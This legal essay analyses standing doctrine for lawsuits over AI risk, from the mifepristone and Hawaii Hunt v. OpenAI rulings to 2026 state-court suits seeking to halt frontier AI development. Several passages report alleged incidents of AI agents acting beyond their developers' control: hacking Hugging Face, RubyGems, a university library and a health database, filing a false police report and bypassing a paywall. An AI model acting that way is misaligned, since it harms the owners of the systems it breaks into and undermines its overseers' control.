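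The doctors predicted that looser rules would send more women with complications to emergency rooms. The doctors might then have to complete abortions against their consciences, or take time away from other patients to treat these women. Kavanaugh, who wrote the opinion, agreed that being forced to act against one's conscience is a concrete injury. But federal law lets doctors refuse, and the plaintiffs couldn't name a doctor who had been forced to take part since 2000. They also had no evidence for the claim about lost time, and Kavanaugh thought it would have failed even with evidence.

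Kavanaugh explained that a chain of causation is too speculative if nobody can predict how the people in it will behave, as in *Clapper*, and too attenuated if the harm is too far removed from what the defendant did, even if it was predictable. If an agency raises a speed limit from 65 to 80 miles per hour, an emergency room doctor can't sue over the change, even though she may have to treat more crash victims. Nor can a paediatrician sue to stop a school football league that will bring her more patients with concussions. Otherwise, he wrote, firefighters could challenge building codes, police officers could challenge criminal justice policy, and eventually nearly anyone could challenge nearly any government action.

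The rule against attenuated chains is a separate obstacle for anyone suing over a risk, because better evidence about probability doesn't remove it. Kavanaugh accepted that attenuation is a "question of degree" and did not say how many steps are too many. His examples make the most sense if the problem is that the doctor's harm is a by-product of somebody else's. A driver on the faster road is closer to the danger than the doctor, but after the tyre-pressure case he would still have to show that his own risk was large enough. By the same reasoning, someone who expects an AI system to kill them is like the driver, and a policy expert who has to spend more time warning people about that danger is like the doctor.

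Kavanaugh wrote that the injury requirement stops "concerned bystanders" from using federal courts to promote their values. In a footnote, he added that distress at other people's conduct is not an injury that gives someone standing to challenge the rule allowing it. This leaves open the question from *TransUnion* of whether a person's distress at a danger to themselves can count as an injury.

Kavanaugh also rejected the argument that these plaintiffs must have standing because otherwise nobody might have it. He doubted that nobody else could sue, but said that even then these plaintiffs would not gain standing, since the Constitution leaves some issues to politics. His view may be compatible with Stevens's seemingly contrary warning in *Massachusetts v. EPA* about harmful government actions that nobody could question. Stevens may have been protecting people who share a real injury with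 many others, while Kavanaugh was turning away people who had none.

### Organisations that spend money on a cause

The medical associations also claimed an injury of their own. They had paid for studies of mifepristone, drafted petitions to the FDA and campaigned against its decisions, which left less money for their other work. Lawyers call this kind of injury diversion of resources. The associations relied on *Havens Realty Corp. v. Coleman* (1982), in which the Supreme Court had let HOME, an organisation that counselled people looking for housing, sue an apartment owner. The owner had lied to HOME's Black employees about which apartments were available, and the Court held that the lies had impaired the counselling.

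Kavanaugh limited *Havens* to cases with similar facts. The owner's lies had interfered directly with HOME's core business, much as a manufacturer harms a retailer by selling it defective goods. The FDA had done nothing similar to the medical associations, which had chosen to spend money opposing it. Kavanaugh wrote that an organisation without a concrete injury cannot "spend its way into standing" through research and advocacy, because any group in America could then challenge almost any federal policy by spending one dollar against it. Alito had treated spending on precautions in much the same way in *Clapper*.

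Commentators disagreed about how much the Court had changed the law. A contributor to The Volokh Conspiracy wrote that the Court had effectively abandoned *Havens*. The National Law Review's *SCOTUS Update* said the focus on core business activities clarified a requirement already in *Havens*. The second description fits the opinion better, since Kavanaugh did not disturb the result in *Havens*. But it understates the practical effect on campaign groups, which can no longer count their campaigning as an injury.

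A charity that spends $2 million a year researching and publicising the dangers of one company's AI models would not gain standing in federal court from that spending, however useful the research is. California has its own rule for organisations. Suppose another charity runs a helpline for small businesses that hackers have attacked, and its calls triple after AI systems begin carrying out attacks. Its core service has suffered, but a judge might compare the extra callers to the doctor's extra patients and find no standing. The helpline would have a much better claim if an AI system broke into its own computers.

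Thomas agreed with the decision but wanted the Court to reconsider whether an organisation may sue over its members' injuries. He noted that a group for retired people with almost 38 million members can sue if just one of them is injured. No other justice joined him. If the Court adopted his view, a group like NRDC could no longer bring a case like the one over methyl bromide, and its members would have to sue in their own names.

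### Keeping ChatGPT out of Hawaii

Tamlyn Hunt, a lawyer who lives in Hawaii, spent two years trying to persuade state legislators to create an Office of AI Safety, but the bills failed early. He then sued OpenAI in federal court on May 6, 2025, representing himself. He asked for an injunction barring the company from offering its products in Hawaii until it could show that it had comprehensive safety measures.

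In Scientific American's *Why I'm Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*, Hunt wrote that he wanted a pause, not a permanent ban. He mainly wanted OpenAI to do what it had already promised or endorsed, including its commitment to spend 20% of its resources on safety research. He also asked for safeguards against election manipulation and protection for Hawaii's cultural and natural resources.

Hunt brought five claims, all under Hawaii law. Three were product liability claims, which alleged that OpenAI's systems were defective, that it had designed them negligently, and that it had failed to warn people about them. The fourth alleged a public nuisance, meaning an unreasonable interference with rights the public shares. The fifth relied on the public trust doctrine, under which Hawaii must protect its natural resources. According to MLex's *OpenAI seeks to dismiss Hawaii lawsuit over safety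 commitments* (2025), OpenAI replied that Hunt had not alleged a sufficient injury, that nuisance law does not cover "potential and abstract harm" from a lawful product, and that his real complaints were about policy.

On September 17, 2025, Judge Jill Otake of the US District Court for the District of Hawaii dismissed *Hunt v. OpenAI, Inc* for lack of standing. She observed that OpenAI did not appear to dispute that AI carries some risks. The company objected that Hunt was not the right person to bring a suit over them and that they should not be addressed in court.

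### "Could", "may" and "might"

Otake used the strict "certainly impending" wording from *Clapper* and did not mention the "substantial risk" alternative. She quoted eight passages from Hunt's complaint and emphasised the tentative word in each. Hunt had alleged, for example, that professional jobs "could" disappear, that tourism faced "potential" disruption, and that AI systems "may" misrepresent Hawaiian culture. Otake held that these harms were too speculative, and that the economic and social ones were also too vague to be concrete.

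The quoted passages did not indicate how likely the harms were, when they would occur or what would cause them, so Hunt would probably have lost under the "substantial risk" wording too. He can't have lost just because of his choice of verbs. Anyone who describes a risk honestly has to say that the harm may or could happen, and changing every "could" to "will" would not have made his complaint more convincing. In his article, he was slightly more specific about jobs, predicting significant disruption within five to seven years.

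The eight passages concern jobs, tourism, culture, language, military infrastructure, misinformation and inequality. None of them describes people dying or losing control of AI, although Hunt's complaint also reported warnings about advanced AI from experts and OpenAI's leaders. Otake did not discuss whether a chance of mass death could be an injury in fact, so her decision is weaker authority on catastrophic AI risk than one might expect from a case brought by an AI-safety advocate.

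### Hawaii's problems and Hunt's own

Otake also held that Hunt had not shown any injury to himself. Hunt had described dangers to Hawaii's economy, culture and society, but had not explained how these would "impact him differently" from other residents.

That requirement is too strict if taken literally. Under *Akins*, many people can share a concrete injury, so Hunt did not have to be worse off than his neighbours. But he described what might happen to Hawaii without saying how it would affect him. He said that AI threatened professional jobs in Hawaii, and since he is a lawyer, he could have alleged a specific threat to his own income. That threat would at least have been personal.

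Hunt relied instead on his expertise in AI safety and his long advocacy, and cited decisions in which, he said, the Hawaii Supreme Court had accepted similar grounds for standing. Otake answered that federal courts have stricter rules. She cited a 1988 Ninth Circuit decision that a man's "computer expertise" did not give him a personal stake, and a 1972 Supreme Court decision that the Sierra Club's long concern and experience did not give it standing.

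This part of the ruling is convincing. Knowing more about a danger doesn't increase a person's risk, just as the *TransUnion* class members' ignorance didn't reduce theirs. An expert can still be a very useful witness for somebody who is at risk.

### The other AI companies

OpenAI argued that an injunction would not help Hunt because other companies could keep offering similar systems in Hawaii. Hunt replied that OpenAI dominated the market, and that under *Massachusetts v. EPA* he could seek relief against a major contributor to a problem even if other contributors remained. Otake agreed with OpenAI, reasoning that *Massachusetts* was different because Congress had given the state a procedural right that Hunt lacked. Hurwitz had read the case the same way in *Juliana*, and his opinion bound trial judges in Hawaii.

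For most of the harms Hunt described, OpenAI had a good point even without that reading. An employer who wants to replace clerks with a chatbot can buy one from another company. If OpenAI supplied 60% of the AI that people in Hawaii use, and 80% of its users would switch to a competitor if they lost access, the injunction would reduce AI use there by only 12%.

The argument is much weaker for a danger that comes from a company's own systems. If five companies each independently created a 1% chance of a disaster, the total chance would be about 4.9%. A court order stopping one of them would lower it to about 3.9%, removing about a fifth of the danger. The other four could cancel out that benefit only by taking more risks themselves, for example by racing to win the stopped company's customers.

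But Hunt's injunction would have done little about that kind of danger, because it covered only the products that OpenAI offered in one state. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* describes a July 2026 cyberattack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, by hundreds of AI agents (programs that can carry out tasks on their own) running on experimental OpenAI models. OpenAI should have contained these agents in its research environment, and their operation did not depend on whether people in Honolulu could use ChatGPT.

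### The second complaint

Otake thought Hunt might still be able to describe a real injury, so she gave him until October 8, 2025 to rewrite four of his claims, but not the public trust claim. Hunt had argued in a July brief that the public trust doctrine made Hawaii a leader in preventing "irreversible technological harm", according to MLex's *OpenAI's motion to dismiss Hawaii lawsuit over safety commitments should be denied* (2025). Otake replied that the doctrine imposes duties on the state and its agencies, and OpenAI is a private company. She also warned Hunt that, because he is a lawyer, she would not give him the leniency judges usually show people who represent themselves.

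She did not decide OpenAI's other argument, that the case raised a political question. Federal courts refuse to decide such questions because the Constitution leaves them to Congress or the President. Hunt had written that he was not comfortable leaving AI to either of them, since neither had regulated it. His reasoning is close to the argument that Kavanaugh rejected in the mifepristone case.

Hunt filed a new complaint and again asked for an injunction. On October 9, the judge ordered OpenAI to respond, according to Law360's *Judge Wants OpenAI's Response To Motion For Restraining Order* (2025). A week later, Mealey's *OpenAI Says Hawaii Man's Complaints About AI Not Grounds For Injunction* (2025) reported that OpenAI had repeated its arguments that possible future harms were not an injury and that banning it from Hawaii would not prevent them. No ruling on the second complaint seems to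 have been reported.

### *Cousart* and the town hall

Otake also cited *Cousart v. OpenAI*, which Judge Vince Chhabria had dismissed in San Francisco in May 2024. Chhabria accepted that AI might raise "grave concerns for society", but told the plaintiffs that they were "in a court of law, not a town hall meeting". Three weeks later, Kavanaugh similarly wrote that a federal court is not "a town square, or a faculty lounge".

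*Cousart* was mainly a privacy suit (Hughes, 2024, *OpenAI gets dismissal of privacy lawsuit filed by software engineers*), although the remark makes it sound like a ruling that nobody can sue over AI risk. The engineers accused OpenAI and Microsoft of training AI on stolen personal data, and hoped to represent a larger class. They relied on California's Unfair Competition Law and other state laws, according to Mealey's *Judge Faults Lengthy ChatGPT Complaint As Akin To Town Hall Fodder* (2024).

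Judge Chhabria dismissed the engineers' 204-page complaint in a two-page order. He found so many "unnecessary and distracting allegations" that he could hardly tell whether the legal claims were adequate (Brittain, 2024). He let the engineers refile, and their lawyer promised "precision and brevity".

Otake was entitled to cite Chhabria for the view that policy complaints do not belong in federal court. But Chhabria reportedly dismissed *Cousart* because of the length and irrelevance of the allegations, so the case adds little to the law of standing. A person with an ordinary claim, such as that an AI company took their data, already alleges a past event and a personal connection to it. *Cousart* suggests that adding a long account of the dangers to humanity may only make the judge lose patience.

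### What better drafting could fix

Another plaintiff could avoid some of Hunt's problems by writing a better complaint, but others come from the law of standing or from the facts.

| Obstacle | Could a better complaint remove it? |
|---|---|
| The harms "could" or "may" happen | Partly, with evidence of how likely and how soon they are |
| No harm to the plaintiff personally | Yes, if the plaintiff is really at risk |
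| Expertise is not a personal stake | No |
| Other companies would continue | Partly, by suing them too or by focusing on a danger from one company's own systems |
| A private company has no public trust duty | No |
| AI policy may be a political question (undecided) | Perhaps, by asking for a narrower order |

The harms that are easiest to plead are not the ones that worry most AI-safety advocates. For example, a translator in Honolulu who had lost half her income since her clients began using ChatGPT would have a concrete, personal injury that had already happened. But she could not rely on that injury to demand more research on keeping AI under human control, because the research would not bring her clients back.

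When the alleged harm is a catastrophe, the remedy fits the harm better, but the harm is harder to prove. Suppose a credible expert testified that there was a 5% chance of AI killing everyone in Hawaii within 20 years. Hunt could then truthfully say that he faced a 5% risk of death. That is 10,000 times the 1-in-200,000 risk of skin cancer in *NRDC*, but it is far from "certainly impending" and well below the 33% that Diaz found insufficient in *Beck*. A judge who followed *Baur*, the mad cow case, might accept the lower probability because the harm is so severe. The outcome would depend on which of these decisions the judge followed, and Hunt could not determine that by rewriting his complaint.

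Two of the possible improvements also conflict. To get around the problem of competitors, a plaintiff could sue all the leading AI companies and ask for an order that covers how they train and test their models everywhere. But a judge would then have to decide how an entire industry should operate and supervise the results, which is close to what Hurwitz, in *Juliana*, said a court could not do. A narrow order is easier for a court to issue but less likely to protect anyone. Hunt asked for a ban in a single state and lost partly because the ban would achieve too little.

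### Ordinary AI harms in federal court

Federal judges have applied the same rules to less dramatic risks from AI. In *Raw Story v. OpenAI*, news outlets sued over the use of their articles to train ChatGPT. JURIST's *US judge dismisses media outlets' copyright suit against OpenAI* (2024) reported that Judge McMahon refused an injunction because the outlets had not shown a "substantial risk" that ChatGPT would reproduce their articles word for word. The judge reasoned that ChatGPT was unlikely to repeat any particular article because its training data came from so many sources.

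Although ChatGPT might well copy someone's article, McMahon required a substantial risk that it would copy these plaintiffs' articles, just as Scalia had required a named hiker in *Summers*. Still, she treated the risk as something that evidence could establish, and left room for the outlets to later allege an adequate injury.

Plaintiffs can show standing more easily once the harm has happened. The Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* describes a suit brought for the estate of Soelberg, a Connecticut man who killed his mother and himself in August 2025. The estate alleges that ChatGPT reinforced his delusion that his family and friends were trying to kill him. A death is plainly an injury in fact, so the dispute can move on to whether OpenAI caused it and is legally responsible.

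The estate also asks for additional safety measures in ChatGPT's design. *Lyons*, the chokehold case, could be an obstacle to that request because ChatGPT can't harm Soelberg again. If a federal judge applied *Lyons* strictly, the estate could recover money for his death, but someone else, probably a current user at real risk, would have to ask for the safety measures.

### The move to state courts

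No federal suit over catastrophic AI risk seems to have followed *Hunt* in 2026, although that year's events gave plaintiffs much more to allege. The main suits went to California's state courts. A public interest law group sued OpenAI there over the Hugging Face attack, as Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* reported, and the state's Attorney General filed a complaint in San Francisco about the same attack. In November, four organisations filed Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) in the same court against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX companies.

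Hunt could have chosen a state court too. All his claims were under Hawaii law, and a federal court could hear them only because he and OpenAI were from different states. OpenAI could probably have moved a state case to federal court for the same reason. But if a federal judge finds that the plaintiff in a case moved this way has no standing, the judge normally has to send the case back to state court instead of dismissing it. Hunt could then have argued for standing under the Hawaii decisions that Otake could not apply.

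## The 2026 state-court suits to halt frontier AI development

The plaintiffs who sued in state court in 2026 asked for much more than Hunt had. On November 12, four nonprofit organisations filed *Irreplaceable Education Fund v. Anthropic* in San Francisco Superior Court and asked a judge to stop five leading AI companies from building more capable models. Florida had asked one of its own judges for a similar order against OpenAI in September. State law determines who may bring these cases, and it does not require Florida or the nonprofits to show that AI is likely to harm them.

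### Four nonprofits and five companies

The plaintiffs are the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Heat Initiative, the Alliance for Secure AI and Public Citizen, the consumer group that lost the tyre-pressure case. Hunt had sued only OpenAI, which argued that its competitors would keep developing frontier AI even if it stopped. The nonprofits partly avoid that argument by also suing Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI business.

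The nonprofits rely on California's Unfair Competition Law (UCL), which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. A practice is "unlawful" if it breaks some other law, so the UCL can let people enforce laws that give them no right to sue. Under the UCL, a judge can order a company to stop a practice or return money it took, but can't award damages, so the law suits plaintiffs who only want an injunction.

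According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), the nonprofits call five practices unlawful:

- recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems
- developing artificial general intelligence (AI that at least matches people at most mental tasks) or superintelligence
- deploying advanced systems that pose catastrophic risks
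- deploying systems that hack other people's computers
- deploying systems that can escape their developers' control

The nonprofits also argue that the companies are creating a public nuisance. Swenson (2026), in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, reported that they accuse the companies of endangering public health and interfering with the use of property such as computer systems. These accusations closely follow California's definition of a nuisance. A private person in California can normally sue over a public nuisance only if it injures them in some special way. By treating the nuisance as an unlawful business practice, the nonprofits may be able to rely on the UCL's standing rule instead.

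According to *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX* (Hetzscholdt, 2026), the nonprofits want an order that would bar the companies from developing or deploying any system more capable than their most advanced ones as of November 12, 2026. The order would also bar them from letting AI systems autonomously conduct or direct research aimed at more capable AI.

### The incidents and the executives' estimates

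The nonprofits could begin with past incidents, whereas Hunt had mostly described what AI might do. Irreplaceable Education Fund and the other plaintiffs allege that OpenAI took days to discover that its agents had attacked another company's platform in July. They also allege that OpenAI's agents tried to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library and got into an Australian government health database. Anthropic's models, they say, sent a false report to the Philadelphia police and bypassed a paywall to reach Georgia's vote-count data.

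These incidents are good evidence that the companies don't fully control their agents, but weaker evidence that a catastrophe is coming, since bypassing a paywall is far less serious than killing people. All the incidents involve OpenAI or Anthropic, so they give a judge less reason to stop the other three companies.

The nonprofits support their claims about the larger danger by quoting the people who run the companies. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has put the chance of AI's future going "really, really badly" at about 25%. Elon Musk of SpaceX has warned of "civilization destruction". Sam Altman, who now runs OpenAI, said in 2015 that AI would probably "lead to the end of the world" but that there would be great companies in the meantime. Anthropic told investors in November 2026 that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident.

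A company can't easily dismiss its own chief executive's warning as speculation. But Amodei's 25% is his own guess about the whole future of AI, and "really, really badly" could mean many things short of extinction. The figure doesn't show how much of the danger comes from Anthropic, or how much an injunction would remove. The warning to investors is weaker evidence than it sounds, because companies selling shares have good reason to list every risk they can think of. The quotations are better evidence that the companies knew about the danger than of how large it is.

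Hetzscholdt finds the evidence of safety and control problems substantial but the claims about existential threats speculative. He argues that a developer can control a system without fully understanding it, and points out that people use aircraft and medicines whose behaviour nobody can predict with certainty. Those examples don't help the companies much, because federal regulators must approve a new type of airliner before an American airline can fly it, and a new medicine before a drug company can sell it.

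If these candid warnings become the main evidence against a company in court, its executives may stop giving them.

### Lost money or property

Until 2004, anyone could sue under California's Unfair Competition Law (UCL) on behalf of the public, even if the business practice they challenged had not affected them. Some lawyers abused this. The Trevor Law Group, for example, demanded settlements from car repair shops and restaurants over minor violations. In November 2004, California voters passed Proposition 64, which lets private plaintiffs sue only if they have "suffered injury in fact" and "lost money or property" because of the unfair practice.

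The voters who passed Proposition 64 took "injury in fact" from federal law, and the measure expressly refers to the standing requirements of the US Constitution. So although Article III itself does not apply to the nonprofits' state-court suits, some arguments based on it still do.

The requirement of lost money or property is stricter than the federal test in that it excludes people whose only injury is physical danger. But anyone who has lost even a little money can easily meet it. In *Kwikset Corp. v. Superior Court* (2011), the California Supreme Court let buyers sue over locks falsely labelled "Made in U.S.A." that they said they would not have bought otherwise.

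An organisation can't rely on its members' losses either. The California Supreme Court held in 2009 that a transit workers' union could not sue under the UCL on behalf of its members when the union had lost nothing. So the nonprofits cannot base standing on the danger to their members, as NRDC did with its half a million members.

The most helpful precedent for these suits is *California Medical Association v. Aetna Health of California Inc.* (2023). Aetna, a health insurer, had a policy of penalising doctors who referred patients to providers outside its network. The doctors' association said its staff had spent 200 to 250 hours responding to the policy, including advising doctors about it. At $60 an hour, that would be $12,000 to $15,000.

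The California Supreme Court unanimously held that staff time diverted to respond to a policy could be enough to give an association standing. The association's payroll might have been the same without the policy, but it lost hours that staff could have spent on other work. To qualify, an organisation must have a genuine mission that existed before the dispute, and it must have spent the resources responding to a practice that threatened that mission. The costs of the lawsuit, or of preparing for it, don't count.

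The table shows how these rules apply to several possible plaintiffs in a suit over AI.

| Plaintiff | Could they sue under the UCL? |
|---|---|
| A resident who faces a risk of death but has lost no money | No |
| An organisation whose members have lost money but which has lost none itself | No |
| A translator who has lost income | Probably, if an unlawful or unfair practice caused the loss |
| A charity that moved staff from other work to respond to the practice | Yes, if it meets the conditions in *Aetna* |
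| California's Attorney General | Yes, without any loss |

### Whether the nonprofits fit *Aetna*

Swenson reports that the plaintiffs say they had to divert resources from other planned work to address the acute harms each company's models threaten. This is close to the loss the California Supreme Court accepted in *Aetna*, but the plaintiffs will eventually need evidence of who did what and when.

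Public Citizen probably has the easiest case. It was campaigning for consumers decades before ChatGPT existed, and it also works on medicines, health care and campaign finance. If it moved a lawyer from drug prices to AI agents, it lost that lawyer's work on drug prices.

The Alliance for Secure AI has a harder case. Its purpose is to work on the dangers of AI, so the companies will say that it was only doing its usual work. It could reply that *Aetna* requires the spending to serve the organisation's mission, but it would still have to show that the challenged practices made it change its work. It could do so if, for example, an analyst had dropped a planned report on chatbots to write guidance for hospitals after the July attack.

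The loss must also result from the practice that the plaintiff wants to stop. If Heat Initiative spent money helping parents whose children talk to chatbots, that would not obviously give it standing to challenge recursive self-improvement. Money spent responding to the agents' attacks is much more closely tied to the hacking claim. Time the nonprofits' staff spent planning the lawsuit would not count.

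The companies' best argument is probably that federal law has changed since *Aetna*. In the mifepristone case a year later, the US Supreme Court held that a group can't gain standing by spending money to oppose a policy. If "injury in fact" in the UCL means whatever it currently means in federal court, the companies can argue that the California rule changed too.

A San Francisco trial judge should probably reject that argument. *Aetna* is the California Supreme Court's interpretation of a California statute, and lower courts in the state must follow it. Voters in 2004 also can't have meant to adopt a decision from 2024. The California Supreme Court could reconsider *Aetna*, but in the meantime the companies have a more modest argument. The medical association in *Aetna* was helping doctors deal with a policy that already applied to them. If the nonprofits mostly spent their money on press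 releases and lobbying, the companies can argue that this was a different kind of response.

On this theory, the nonprofits' injury is the staff time, not the danger. A charity that had spent the same hours responding to the same practices would have the same loss even if the chance of catastrophe were one in a million instead of 25%. Its neighbour, who faces the same danger but has spent nothing, could not sue. The theory avoids the arguments about probability that occupied the judges in *NRDC* and *Clapper*, but only on standing, and the nonprofits must still convince a judge that the danger is serious enough to justify the order they want.

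Even the first stage can take years. The medical association sued in 2012, and the California Supreme Court's decision 11 years later only allowed its case to continue.

### Florida v. OpenAI

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and Sam Altman on June 1, 2026, in a state court in Highlands County. The state doesn't need to have lost money to sue. The suit makes ten claims, including deceptive trade practices, negligence and public nuisance, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). Florida is seeking damages, an injunction and penalties of up to $10,000 per violation.

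In its *Complaint* (2026), the Florida Office of the Attorney General accuses OpenAI of marketing ChatGPT as safe while it helped mass shooters, encouraged vulnerable people to kill themselves and addicted children. The office bases its right to sue on its authority to enforce Florida's consumer-protection law and common law in the public interest. The consumer-protection law lets the state seek an injunction against anyone who has violated it, is violating it or is "otherwise likely to violate" it.

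This is how governments normally enforce the law. A prosecutor who charges a drunk driver doesn't have to show that the driver nearly hit anyone. The state has an interest in people obeying its laws, and a violation harms that interest even if nobody is hurt. So Florida doesn't need the "special solicitude" that Stevens gave Massachusetts in federal court.

Kavanaugh's worry in *TransUnion* about private plaintiffs taking over law enforcement doesn't apply either, because Uthmeier is a public official. Law360's *Florida AG Sues OpenAI, Says ChatGPT Is Aiding Violence* reports that private lawyers are helping him, but they represent the state.

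### The September motion and OpenAI's pause

On September 28, Uthmeier asked for a temporary injunction, which would apply while the case continues. *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026) reported that he wants the judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails. He also wants to keep minors in Florida off ChatGPT, stop OpenAI from misrepresenting its safety, and stop the chatbot from using human-like language or prolonging conversations to keep people engaged. *Florida asks court to impose guardrails on ChatGPT* (Walker and Lotz, 2026) reported that he believes OpenAI cannot properly regulate its own technology.

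The state's evidence includes the Hugging Face attack, another on the coding service RubyGems, and attempts to hack US government websites. Its lawyers also argue that the defendants have publicly endorsed the kind of restraint the state wants, and have "asked the government to tie them to the mast", as Odysseus had his sailors do to keep him from the Sirens.

That argument is weaker than it sounds, because OpenAI can want rules for every company without agreeing to an order that binds only OpenAI. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, made roughly this point, saying the company wanted policies for the whole industry.

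The request to bar new models also fits the lawsuit less well than the other requests. Florida filed its complaint before the July attack and mostly accused OpenAI of misleading and harming Floridians who use ChatGPT. A judge who agrees could sensibly order OpenAI to stop calling ChatGPT safe. It is less clear why deceptive advertising in Florida should let a judge there control experiments in San Francisco on models that nobody in Florida can use. The nuisance claim might provide the connection, especially if the state amends its complaint to cover the agents.

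Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reported that, after Florida filed its motion, Pusateri said OpenAI had paused training its most capable models and would not resume until they had additional safeguards. The timing doesn't show that the motion caused the pause, since OpenAI could have had its own reasons and had just been through months of bad publicity about its agents.

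The pause makes an immediate order less urgent, much as the city's suspension of most chokeholds did in *Lyons*. But Florida wants someone independent, rather than OpenAI, to decide when the company's safeguards are good enough. Claims Journal reported that Florida's motion was still pending in mid-November. No court had ruled on the nonprofits' claims by then either.

### Eight more states

On October 14, eight more states sued OpenAI in their own courts: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) found that the states share lawyers and that large parts of the complaints are identical. The states mainly accuse OpenAI of claiming its products were safe when they were harmful, particularly to children. They also accuse it of collecting children's data without proper consent.

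Catastrophic risk is a smaller part of these cases. The states cite OpenAI's admissions about the Hugging Face attack, and Iowa makes a separate claim about how the company tests autonomous agents. According to Claims Journal, the states want penalties and an order barring OpenAI from developing self-improving AI unless it can ensure the models are aligned with human values.

Nobody knows how to ensure that, at least for systems much more capable than today's. The order would therefore amount to a ban for now, although it sounds like a safety condition.

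With Florida's, there are now nine similar state suits. If each had an independent 10% chance of producing an order that stopped OpenAI's research everywhere, the chance of at least one such order would be

1 − 0.9^9 ≈ 61%

The real figure is probably lower, because the suits are so similar that an argument that defeats one may defeat most of them. Judges in one state may also hesitate to stop research in another. But OpenAI's opponents need an order to stop research from only one of the nine states. Judges in different states could also give OpenAI conflicting instructions about what safeguards it needs.

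### Moving a case to federal court

The companies might prefer federal court, where Otake dismissed Hunt's first complaint. A defendant can move a case from state to federal court, a step called removal, if the federal court could have heard it originally. That usually means the two sides come from different states or the claim depends on federal law.

Removal to federal court based on diversity jurisdiction is difficult in both of the main suits. Defendants normally can't remove a case on this basis if it was filed in the home state of any of them, and one suit was filed in California, where OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are all based. Florida's suit doesn't qualify because a state is not a citizen of any state for diversity purposes.

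Neither suit openly depends on federal law. The Florida Office of the Attorney General expressly disclaimed any federal claim and said it cited federal statutes only to show public policy. The nonprofits sued under the UCL, a California law, but a UCL claim borrows its rules from other laws. If the nonprofits could prove that the hacking was unlawful only by relying on the federal computer-crime statute, the companies would have a better argument for removal to federal court.

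Plaintiffs can sometimes return a removed case to state court by dropping their federal claims. In *Royal Canin v. Wullschleger* (2025), the US Supreme Court held that once a plaintiff deletes the federal claims that brought a case to federal court, the federal court must send the remaining state claims back to state court.

If the companies get the nonprofits' case into federal court anyway, Article III will apply. Because the companies chose that court, they will have to show that the nonprofits have standing. If they can't, a federal statute requires the judge to remand the case (send it back to the state court).

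In *Collier v. SP Plus Corp.* (2018), two customers sued a company that ran car parks at an Ohio airport. They filed in an Illinois state court because their receipts showed their cards' expiry dates. The company removed the case to federal court and then argued that the customers had no concrete injury. The Seventh Circuit agreed that they had not alleged one, so it sent the case back to the state court.

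If an AI company removed the nonprofits' suit to federal court and then argued that they lacked standing, winning that argument would only send the case back to state court in San Francisco. The same argument worked against Hunt because he had filed in federal court himself. A federal ruling that the nonprofits had no injury in fact might still help the companies in state court, because California's Unfair Competition Law (UCL) also requires such an injury. The state judge would not have to follow the ruling, but the companies would certainly quote it.

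### Which law forbids it?

Once a court lets the suits proceed, the plaintiffs must show that the companies are breaking the law. The nonprofits' claim about hacking seems the strongest, because breaking into someone else's computer is already a crime. But California's computer-crime statute mostly punishes people who *knowingly* access a system without permission, and the nonprofits say the agents acted without human control. That autonomy makes the incident more frightening, but it may also make it harder to prove that anyone at OpenAI intended it.

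No comparable law prohibits a company from developing superintelligence or using AI to do AI research, so the nonprofits need to show that these activities are a nuisance or an unfair practice.

Nuisance is promising because a dangerous activity can be a nuisance before anyone is hurt. Courts have sometimes treated storing gunpowder near houses as a nuisance, for example. But the danger of gunpowder is well known, and judges generally want strong evidence of future damage before they stop an activity as a nuisance. Plaintiffs therefore still face the questions about probability that the UCL's standing rule avoids.

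California judges disagree about how to identify an unfair practice when the plaintiff isn't a competitor. One common approach weighs the harm from the practice against its usefulness. For frontier AI, that would mean comparing an uncertain chance of catastrophe with uncertain but possibly enormous benefits, the same kind of calculation Posner attempted for the collider. The companies can also point out that the state's legislature has regulated AI without banning its development. That alone doesn't make the practice lawful, since legislatures fail to ban many harmful things, but it may make a judge reluctant to go further than the legislature did.

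### An order that a judge could enforce

The nonprofits' proposed order sets a clear date, but the meaning of "more capable" is less clear. A company can be punished for violating an injunction, so a judge has to tell it fairly precisely what it may not do. A new model might be better at finding software flaws and worse at translation, or equally capable but a tenth of the price. An update that made a model better at noticing its own mistakes would improve safety but might also violate the order.

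If the order limited each company to the level of its own best model, it would also keep the five companies in their November 12 ranking. Developers outside the lawsuit, including those in China, could overtake all five.

Hurwitz's concern in *Juliana* about supervising a whole area of policy came partly from the limits of federal courts, but state judges have similar concerns. In *Desert Healthcare District v. PacifiCare* (2001), a California appeals court refused to use the UCL to police how a health insurer shared financial risk with a group of doctors, because doing so would have involved the court in complicated economic policy. Deciding how fast AI should advance is at least as complicated. A judge could more easily order the companies to keep experimental agents off the open internet, or to let outside experts check their containment before each test. Such an order would do less about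 superintelligence, but it would respond directly to the July attack.

The nonprofits could also struggle to afford an injunction that stops the companies before trial. A California judge who grants one must normally require the plaintiff to post a bond, which compensates the defendant if the injunction turns out to be wrong. A month's delay could cost an AI company far more than a charity could guarantee. A Florida judge can excuse the state from posting a bond, which gives Uthmeier a practical advantage over the nonprofits.

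### Federal law and free speech

The companies may also argue that federal law overrides, or preempts, the states' claims. This defence would be strong if Congress had passed a law setting national rules for frontier AI and excluding state ones, but as Swenson noted, Congress has not regulated the technology. The Trump administration's wish to stay ahead of China is a policy, not a statute, and a President's preference does not normally displace state law by itself.

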